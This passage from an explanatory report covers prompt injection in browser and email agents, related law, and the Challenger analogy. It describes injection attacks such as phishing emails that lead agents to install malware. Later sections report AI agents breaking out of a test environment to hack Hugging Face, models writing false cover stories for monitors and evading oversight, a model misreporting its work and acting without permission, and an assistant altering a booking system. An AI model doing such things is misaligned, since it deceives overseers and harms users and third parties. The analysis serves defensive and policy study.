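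He says the flaw is now rare in websites, but it can still do enormous harm in a widely used product. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Its maker, Progress, patched three critical flaws in just over two weeks. The attacks still affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to figures in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). Fast repairs, which OpenAI relies on for its agents, can't recover data that criminals have already copied.

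The following March, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI urged software makers to eliminate the flaw. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* criticizes manufacturers for still shipping it two decades after it became widely known. The security training company SANS blamed commercial haste in an editor's note to its own *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), writing that "Ship Fast" will always beat "Secure by Design".

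David C fears that prompt injection could cause "a similar wave of breaches", because developers are adding language models to most applications and many don't understand the risk. This time, even developers who understand the risk can only limit the harm.

### The cases compared

| Case | Was a full fix possible? | Who bore the losses? | How long until defaults changed? | What did users lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
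| Office macros | Only by giving up macros | Businesses, schools and public bodies | About 27 years from Concept to the 2022 block | One-click use of macros in downloaded files |
| ActiveX | Only by giving up ActiveX | Users and their employers | 19 years until Edge dropped it | Websites that relied on Windows programs |
| Spectre | Not in the browser alone | Browser makers paid for the redesign | Months in Chrome, over three years in Firefox | Some memory and, for a time, precise timers |
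| Forged email | No, since checks can't detect a dishonest sender | People and companies that paid criminals | 42 years until Google and Yahoo set rules for bulk senders | Some honest forwarded mail |
| SQL injection | Yes | Website owners and the people whose data they held | More than a decade | Almost nothing |

How quickly these changes reached users seems to have depended less on technical difficulty than on how many organisations had to act and how much users lost. Site Isolation was probably the hardest to build, but it reached users fastest. Google could protect Chrome's users by itself, and the change took almost nothing away from them. Parameterised queries were easy but took over a decade to spread. Stopping SQL injection, like stopping forged email, required thousands of separate organisations to act. Blocking macros broke documents that businesses relied on.

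### Did society absorb the risk, or did vendors leave others to pay?

Good evidence supports both readings. Office and email became basic tools of working life despite their flaws, and few people would say that Microsoft should have withheld macros until it could make them safe. But the school district in North Carolina paid $1.4 million because of a weakness it hadn't created, a year after Microsoft built a block and left it off by default.

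The readings conflict less if we separate the decision to ship macros from the choice of defaults. Suppose, as an invented example, that macros save 10 million people an hour a week, worth $30. Over 50 weeks that comes to $15 billion a year, far more than Emotet's known damage. But Microsoft could have shipped macros and blocked them only in files from the internet. If those files accounted for 1% of the benefit, blocking their macros would have cost at most $150 million a year, and less in practice because users could unblock the files they needed. With these numbers, macros were well worth shipping, but it was much less clear that the button should stay in place for downloaded files.

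Microsoft could fairly argue that an earlier block wouldn't have prevented all of Emotet's damage, because criminals would have found other routes, as they did in 2022. It also had customers who wanted the button. But the people who benefited from the button weren't always the ones it harmed, and a vendor that hears mostly from those who benefit will tend to wait too long to act.

### What carries over to agents

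The clearest lesson from macros is that defaults protect people better than options do. Lockdown Mode is an option that most ChatGPT users will never turn on, roughly like Microsoft's 2016 block. Tightening defaults is also less disruptive if vendors do it early. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* describes how companies that disabled macros and ActiveX usually lost productivity. By 2022, companies had spent decades building work around macros. Few businesses depend on browser agents to that extent yet, so a rule that holds outgoing emails for approval would disrupt much less work now than in ten years.

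Only one of the two causes of delay applies to agents. Each vendor can change its own product without waiting for anyone, as Google did with Chrome. But the strongest limits remove features users want, as the macro block did, which makes a long delay more likely.

Agents are also harder to protect than Office in some ways. Office can detect that a file contains a macro, and a user can still read the document after Office blocks the macro. Nobody can reliably detect an injection, and an email agent that refused to read strangers' messages would be much less useful. A macro attack usually needed a person to click a button, while an injection may work without the user doing anything.

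In other ways agents are easier to protect. A vendor can retrain a model and send it to every user within days, while Microsoft's macro block took more than two years to reach every affected program. Designers can also learn from earlier cases such as Site Isolation, which worked because engineers assumed the attack would succeed and moved the valuable data out of reach. But an agent that can read several sites at once brings that data back together.

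The history of macro viruses is also a reason not to be too reassured by the lack of confirmed victims. Melissa came almost four years after Concept, and Emotet's worst year came two decades after that, whereas the public has had browser agents for less than two years.

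## What do governments advise, and what does the law require?

Governments have mostly let companies decide whether to sell browser and email agents. Government security agencies advise people on how to use the products, and their advice is far more cautious than the companies' advertising. Binding rules are arriving more slowly than the advice. The main European rule won't cover new products until December 2027, and the United States has an investigation and some draft bills.

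### The NCSC's test

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has come closest to describing when a company shouldn't use a language model at all. In its December 2025 post, David C argued that designers can only make prompt injection less likely and less harmful, so they must consider the risk that is left. If a system's security "cannot tolerate the remaining risk", it may not be a good use for a language model.

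An agent that compares train times easily passes that test, but one that can send mail from a hospital manager's account probably fails it unless something other than the model limits what it can send. David C was writing for security professionals, who usually judge risks to their own organisation. A vendor that applies the test to a consumer product has to decide how much risk its customers and the people who write to them can tolerate.

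He recommends putting more effort into deterministic safeguards than into keeping malicious text away from the model. By that standard, Microsoft's requirement that users send Copilot's drafts themselves is a better safeguard than Anthropic's action check, because the check is itself a model. He distrusts filters that look for known phrases and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" injection.

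He also advises developers to log enough to notice an attack in progress, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed actions may be an early sign of one. An email agent's log would hold much of the user's mail, and the vendor would have to protect that copy too.

### Advice from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Its example of prompt injection is an attacker who puts malicious instructions in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware.

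They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. One of their examples of excessive access is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. For example, a company could ask for fewer weekly status reports instead of having an agent summarise them.

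The more detailed advice covers much of what researchers have proposed for browser and email agents:

- **Access:** give the agent the least access its task requires, and replace permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is done.
- **Human approval:** require it before any high-impact action, and let the designers or operators decide which actions those are, never the agent.
- **Reversibility:** classify actions by their likely impact and by whether anyone can undo them, and keep a way to roll back.
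- **Staged release:** add access and autonomy gradually, and take them away again after failures.

Some of this advice is hard to apply to a browser. The agencies list "network egress", meaning data leaving the network, among the actions that may need a person's approval. A browser agent that followed this literally would ask for approval before opening every page. The agencies don't discuss approval fatigue, which would soon make those prompts useless.

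The agencies also think it can be nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, because current evaluations may give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. That fits Anthropic's browser tests, where better attackers had far more success against the same model and safeguards.

### How the products compare

The joint guidance is for organisations, but in August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals almost the same advice. This followed an ABC News report that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. No attacker was involved, so prompt injection isn't the only reason for caution.

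| Official advice | What vendors offer |
|---|---|
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Google promotes Gemini Spark for sorting a parent's email |
| Avoid broad access | Google's auto browse can reach the sites where the user is signed in |
| Have a person review and approve actions | Claude in Chrome approves most of its own actions by default and can send email without asking |
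| Add access and autonomy gradually | Anthropic released its extension in stages, but usually added users and powers together |
| Favour actions that someone can undo | Anthropic forbids permanent deletion of emails, but a sent email is hard to take back |

Someone following the Australian advice could use a browser agent to compare laptops but couldn't give an agent access to their inbox, because a mailbox is sensitive by almost any definition.

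Vendors could fairly reply that the advice covers every kind of agent, including badly made ones, and that the agencies don't assess particular products. An agency may also be more cautious because it would share the blame for a breach but gets no credit for the time agents save people. So the advice is weak evidence of how often any one agent fails, but better evidence that specialists with nothing to sell don't yet trust this kind of product with sensitive accounts. The agencies don't go as far as Gartner, which advises blocking AI browsers.

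### Does the EU ban products with a flaw like this?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and hardware that connect to a device or network. One requirement is that products be put on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, that might rule out every agent that reads text from strangers.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and prompt injection easily fits that definition. A vulnerability counts as exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) excludes flaws that work only in theory, for example in a lab. LayerX's BioShocking attack worked on six released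 products, so their makers would struggle to call the flaw theoretical. It is harder to call prompt injection exploitable in an agent that has just resisted 1,290 attempts by professionals.

Under the Commission's draft, a flaw counts as known if a major public database lists it. It may also count as known if a researcher reports it privately, the company's own tests find it, or reliable media report it prominently. Vendors have published blog posts about prompt injection, so they can hardly deny knowing about it.

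But the security company NeuralTrust points out that "known exploitable vulnerability" becomes a fuzzy idea when the flaw is a statistical tendency instead of a mistake in a line of code. There are two ways to apply the rule:

- **The whole class counts.** Any agent that an injection might fool has a known exploitable vulnerability, and nobody may sell it.
- **Each working attack counts.** Brave's account takeover in Comet would be a known exploitable vulnerability until Perplexity stopped it. The model's general weakness would be a risk for the maker to assess and reduce.

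The second reading seems more likely, because the ban applies on the basis of the maker's own risk assessment and the Commission calls it a risk-based obligation. The first reading would also cover almost any product that passes strangers' text to a language model, including a simple summariser that can't do much harm.

The second reading could still block a launch. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises how the Commission's final guidance, published in July 2026, treats residual risk. The Commission accepts that makers can't eliminate risk, but they may sell a product only if they have sufficiently addressed what remains. If the available measures aren't enough, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For an email agent, that could mean writing drafts but leaving the user to send them. This is close to the NCSC's test, but national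 authorities will be able to fine companies that don't meet the EU requirement.

A company couldn't defend a launch just by pointing to its competitors. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), the Commission doesn't accept cost, commercial strategy or a maker's willingness to take risks as sufficient reasons to leave a known vulnerability unfixed. A short delay in fixing it may be acceptable for a real security reason, such as fixing several flaws together in a slightly later release.

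Warning users may not help the maker much either. Under the Act, a product's intended purpose includes the uses its maker promotes, and the maker must also assess uses it could reasonably foresee. Anthropic has promoted Claude in Chrome for drafting email replies, so it would have to assess that use whatever it advises on its safety page.

No court has decided whether prompt injection counts as a known exploitable vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, though in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to look to it. As of July 2026, companies also had no official technical standard to follow, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

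### Which products, and from when?

| Date | What starts in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from this date |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies, including the rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities, and consumers can bring collective actions |

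The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that people install, including browser extensions, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Claude in Chrome, Comet and the ChatGPT desktop app should therefore all be covered. Their models run on remote servers, but remote processing counts as part of a product if the product's maker is responsible for the processing and the product can't work without it.

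The Act generally doesn't cover web applications that people use only through a browser. An email agent that runs on the vendor's servers, and that the user controls through a website, might therefore fall outside it, even if it has the same access to the mailbox as an installed agent. That is odd, since an attacker could exploit that access in either case.

Agents on the market before 11 December 2027 can stay under the older rules unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards. An update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or brings risks that the original assessment didn't foresee. Retraining a model to resist more attacks probably wouldn't qualify, but letting an agent approve its own actions by default might. Even after a substantial modification, Orrick notes, the maker of an older product wouldn't have to bring the whole product into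 line with the Act.

Companies may also release unfinished software that doesn't meet the requirements, but only for the limited time they need for testing, and with a visible sign that it doesn't comply and is available only for testing. A "research preview" label wouldn't be enough by itself. Anthropic's pilot with 1,000 trusted testers might have qualified for this exception. Atlas's agent mode probably wouldn't have, because OpenAI offered it to paying customers for everyday work.

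### Will hijackings now come to light?

The reporting rules are already in force and cover agents that were on sale before September 2026. A vendor that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must warn the authorities within 24 hours, then send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. According to the Commission's draft guidance, the vendor must also inform affected users.

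The reporting requirement should produce some of the missing evidence about real victims, but there will be large gaps. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Researchers' demonstrations don't count, and a theft that nobody notices won't be reported. The reports go to the authorities, who don't have to publish them. The reporting website doesn't record when a company became aware of the exploitation, which is when the 24-hour reporting period starts.

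What vendors must report also depends on whether prompt injection is one vulnerability or many. According to Addleshaw Goddard, companies don't have to report a vulnerability if they already knew before 11 September 2026 that someone was actively exploiting it. If all prompt injection is a single vulnerability, a vendor that knew of one real hijacking before that date could argue that it only has to report later ones if they are severe incidents. If each technique is a separate vulnerability, the vendor must report every newly exploited one. The second interpretation would make the duty much more useful, but no court has ruled on this point either.

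### Who pays for the damage?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must have in national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, even if they weren't careless. According to Freshfields, the legal test is the safety a person is entitled to expect. A maker who can still update a product after selling it may also remain responsible for it, Freshfields says, including for damage caused by failing to supply a security update it could have supplied.

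No update can remove prompt injection. But a victim might argue that the vendor could have added a known restriction, such as holding outgoing mail for approval, or that the agent was defective from the start. The vendor would probably answer that nobody is entitled to expect a product that comes with a warning to resist every attack. Courts have not yet settled the question.

Manufacturers have traditionally had a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product. *Development risks defence in the digital age* questions whether that defence still makes sense for AI and software. The defence would be a poor fit for prompt injection anyway, because vendors discovered the flaw long before they launched their agents, even though they can't fix it.

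A bigger obstacle for victims is that the directive covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. If a hijacked agent deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim. If it paid $5,000 to a criminal or leaked their emails, they probably wouldn't, because financial loss and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. Those victims would have to rely on contract, payment or data-protection law. The directive therefore gives vendors only a limited reason to prevent the thefts people fear most from these agents.

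### The United States

American regulators are using older, more general powers. On 30 September 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, the agency sent them formal demands for documents, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). CBS News also reported the demands in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

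Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives more detail from Curi's unnamed source. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

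The inquiry concerns safety incidents in general, and nothing public ties it to prompt injection. The FTC hasn't accused either company of breaking the law. But it could apply its powers to browser and email agents in two ways.

It can act against deceptive claims, which is presumably why it wants to see the marketing. Vendors' frankness helps them, because a company that tells customers the chance of an attack isn't zero is harder to accuse of deception than one that promises to block every attack.

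The FTC can also act against unfair practices. Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits. The FTC could therefore act before anyone is harmed, but it would have to show that serious hijackings are likely, and there is little public evidence of that. It is less clear whether users could reasonably avoid the harm. They can switch Claude in Chrome to manual approval, but they can't see an instruction written in invisible text. No court has applied this test to a hijacked agent.

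Congress may go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might help people who have no contract with the vendor, such as the colleagues and patients whose messages a hijacked agent leaks, but it is less clear that it would help the user. A developer might also argue that the liability clause doesn't cover such a leak because the attacker intended it. Courts would have to decide that if Congress passed the clause and left the point open.

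Liability could affect when companies launch. In the earlier hypothetical of two rivals, a law that made a company pay more than 15% of its users' $20 million in losses would have given it a reason to wait. But the SAFE AI Act is still a draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

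## Does this set a precedent for AI with other unsolved safety problems?

There are few binding rules, so companies mostly decide for themselves when an AI product is safe enough to release. Some critics fear that browser and email agents are lowering the standard they apply. If a company ships an agent with a flaw it can't fix and nothing terrible happens, its staff may find it easier to ship the next system whose behaviour they can't guarantee. Users may get used to trusting such systems, and regulators to allowing them. The next flaw could be worse than prompt injection, such as a tendency to deceive the people the model works for.

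### What happened to Challenger

Critics call this process the "normalisation of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people gradually come to treat departures from a safety standard as normal because no harm has followed. Vaughan developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. It broke apart because the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, failed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

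Vaughan found that NASA had followed its procedures while its standard slipped, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, engineers studied the damage and tried a repair, and the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint, and in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* Vaughan says it "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Each decision started from the previous one, so no single step looked reckless. In a made-up example, if each of ten decisions accepts 20% more risk than the last, the tenth accepts about six times the original amount.

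NASA also read too much into its record. Challenger was lost after 24 launches without a failure. By the formula used earlier for clean previews, 24 successes can't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a failure rate of about 12% per launch. That calculation also assumes the next launch will resemble the earlier ones, but Challenger launched at 17 degrees below the limit that engineers had drawn from past flights. Similarly, an agent's record against past attacks may not predict how it will handle a new kind.

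Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that nobody had hidden the problem. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious the damage was, and those engineers had concluded that it was safe to fly. She calls this "structural secrecy". Because an organisation can discuss a flaw freely and still misjudge it, vendors' openness about prompt injection is only limited reassurance.

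### Are agents following the same path?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes and endorses. Rehberger argues that companies treat unreliable model output as if it were reliable, then relax human oversight because "it worked last time". They "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes real economic harm.

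Claude in Chrome partly fits this description. Anthropic expanded its pilot twice in September 2025 without announcing new test results, but it also kept testing the agent against better attackers, and its later models resisted them much more successfully. A company normalises deviance when it gives an agent more freedom because it hasn't heard of any victims, rather than because the agent has passed harder tests.

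Users may be relaxing their caution more than vendors are. Claude Code's users have come to accept almost all of its permission prompts, although the agent may also have made fewer bad requests. According to a summary by Personal Learnings, even Willison wrote in May 2026 that he no longer reviews every line his coding agents produce, including code for software in real use. He said the agents had become reliable, but warned that skipping review risked normalising deviance. Reliability is a fair reason to expect fewer ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show how an agent will behave when someone is trying to trick it.

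In a 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, Willison predicted that prompt injection would probably lead to an AI "Challenger disaster". A listener's notes, *AI state of the union*, record that he has predicted this for three years running. No such disaster has happened yet, which counts somewhat against him, but NASA could have said the same about the shuttle in 1985, the year before Challenger was lost. The prediction would be easier to judge if he gave a date and a minimum size of loss.

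### Injection as a test of alignment

Prompt injection may also show how well developers can control their models. An injection test is a simple case of alignment, the term researchers use for getting a model to do what the people responsible for it intend. The user wants one thing, a stranger wants another, and the model should follow the user. The developer knows the right answer and can run the test thousands of times. If training can't make a model follow the right person reliably under those conditions, it will probably be even less reliable for behaviour that nobody can easily check.

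Marks, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks nobody can yet align AI dependably and that current methods only "nudge" it towards behaving better. Training against prompt injection fits that description, because it lowers the attack success rate but doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail.

However, a model can fail an injection test without being disloyal to its user. The agents that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian fooled with a forged message were trying to follow the user, but were wrong about who had written it. Better alignment wouldn't fix that mistake unless the agent could also check who wrote the message.

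A model can also pass a prompt injection test and still be poorly aligned. GPT-6 Astra resisted nearly all the indirect attacks in OpenAI's own test, yet OpenAI has warned that Astra can sometimes evade human oversight, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Falling attack success rates are good news for people who use email agents, but they are weak evidence of whether a model would deceive its developer.

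### The case that injection is different

A vendor could reply that tolerating prompt injection doesn't lead to tolerating more dangerous problems, because injection can do only limited harm. A hijacked email agent can't do more than its account permits. A bank can often refund a payment, and a user with a backup can restore deleted files. A leaked mailbox is worse because nobody can take the messages back, but it is still a much smaller loss than the ones people fear from far more capable models.

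This argument is good as long as the company has classified the risk correctly. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA treated O-ring damage as a tolerable problem. The most harm a prompt injection can do also depends on what people let agents do, and vendors keep expanding what agents can do.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If that view is right, the vendors are right to let the technology mature much as browsers did, by releasing imperfect agents and repairing them.

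Shipping agents has produced some useful safeguards. Anthropic's action check compares an agent's actions with the user's request, so it can block a harmful action whether it stems from a planted email or from the model itself. In early tests, it caught 83% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. A company that had never released an agent would have had fewer such cases to learn from.

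Other skills may not carry over. When an injection succeeds, engineers can keep the planted text and replay it until they have fixed the problem. A model pursuing its own aims would leave no such text, and it might behave well whenever it recognised a test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the most advanced unreleased models have hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that once models can trick people, many existing safety methods "sort of go out the window". A company with years of practice at catching injected emails might therefore be overconfident about catching a deceptive model.

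### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Shipping agents probably hasn't taught companies to ignore safety problems in general, since OpenAI didn't release every capable model it had in 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

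After a short delay, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after that report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful hacking. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Rehberger had made much the same point about prompt injection.

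On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

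OpenAI cancelled the release after its test results got worse, whereas NASA responded to worsening O-ring damage by widening its limits. This difference is evidence against the strongest form of the precedent claim.

It is weaker evidence about prompt injection. Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flights to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, while it kept flying with damaged O-rings. An organisation can therefore be strict about one danger while it grows used to another. OpenAI has not announced a similar cancellation over prompt injection, and it didn't cite security when it closed Atlas.

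GPT-6.1 Astra's faults differ from injection because no outsider caused them. But for someone who gives an agent access to their mailbox, the two problems overlap. An agent that acts without asking may carry out a planted instruction before the user can object, and one that misreports its work makes a hijacking harder to discover. OpenAI's decision probably made its email agents safer too, even if injection wasn't the reason for it.

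### Why were companies stricter about these models?

One explanation is that companies are weighing risks sensibly. A deceptive model with advanced hacking abilities could do far more damage than a malicious email, so companies should hold it to a stricter standard.

Another explanation is that AI companies reacted to public failures. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to the journalist Deepa Seetharaman. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists the hack among several incidents that made AI companies rethink their safety assumptions. Prompt injection has had no comparable incident involving ordinary users. If public failures explain the difference, Willison is right to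 worry that companies will become stricter about injection only after somebody gets hurt.

Both explanations may be partly true, and the record so far can't separate them.

The doubts among staff are also hard to interpret. In November, Mills reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, but Mills based the report on more than two dozen sources, which suggests that selling flawed agents hasn't made the companies' staff complacent.

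But the engineers who worked on Challenger's boosters weren't complacent either. They objected to the launch and were overruled. Employees' worries matter only if they can stop a release, and some told Mills they fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it may hold back even when that hurts the company, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

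Some employees want to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some misuse, but staff would still use those models for real work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses an unreleased model called Model 2 heavily for coding and other tasks. The company says that training models it doesn't intend to release is standard practice, so withholding Model 2 isn't much evidence of restraint. Outsiders would also find it harder to notice a gradual loss of caution inside a company than in a product that researchers can buy and attack.

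### How to test the precedent claim

Shipping agents with prompt injection unsolved sets a precedent if it makes companies, users or regulators more willing to accept other unsolved flaws. A later careless release wouldn't prove this effect, because competition could also cause one. Proof would require evidence that people relied on the earlier experience with agents.

| Group | Would support the claim | Would undermine it |
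|---|---|---|
| Companies | Managers defend releasing a deceptive model by noting that agents shipped with injection unsolved | A company delays an agent because it failed an injection limit set in advance, before any known victim |
| Users | People give agents more access after a few quiet months, even when tests show no improvement | People give more access after better test results and withdraw it after worse ones |
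| Regulators | Authorities cite their tolerance of injection as a reason to allow another unsolved flaw | Authorities demand stronger evidence of safety as the possible harm grows |

The first real test for regulators may be the EU's rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities. If authorities treat prompt injection in general as a risk to manage, and only particular attacks as breaches of the rule, makers of AI with other statistical flaws will probably ask for the same treatment. That could be reasonable if a flaw's consequences are limited, but dangerous if they aren't. American authorities don't look complacent at the moment. The FTC is investigating both companies, and members of Congress are drafting powers to block dangerous models.

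OpenAI has already created a useful test for companies by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. If it published the scores that kept the model from release and reported the same measurements for every later model, outsiders could see whether each new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or whether OpenAI had lowered that standard.
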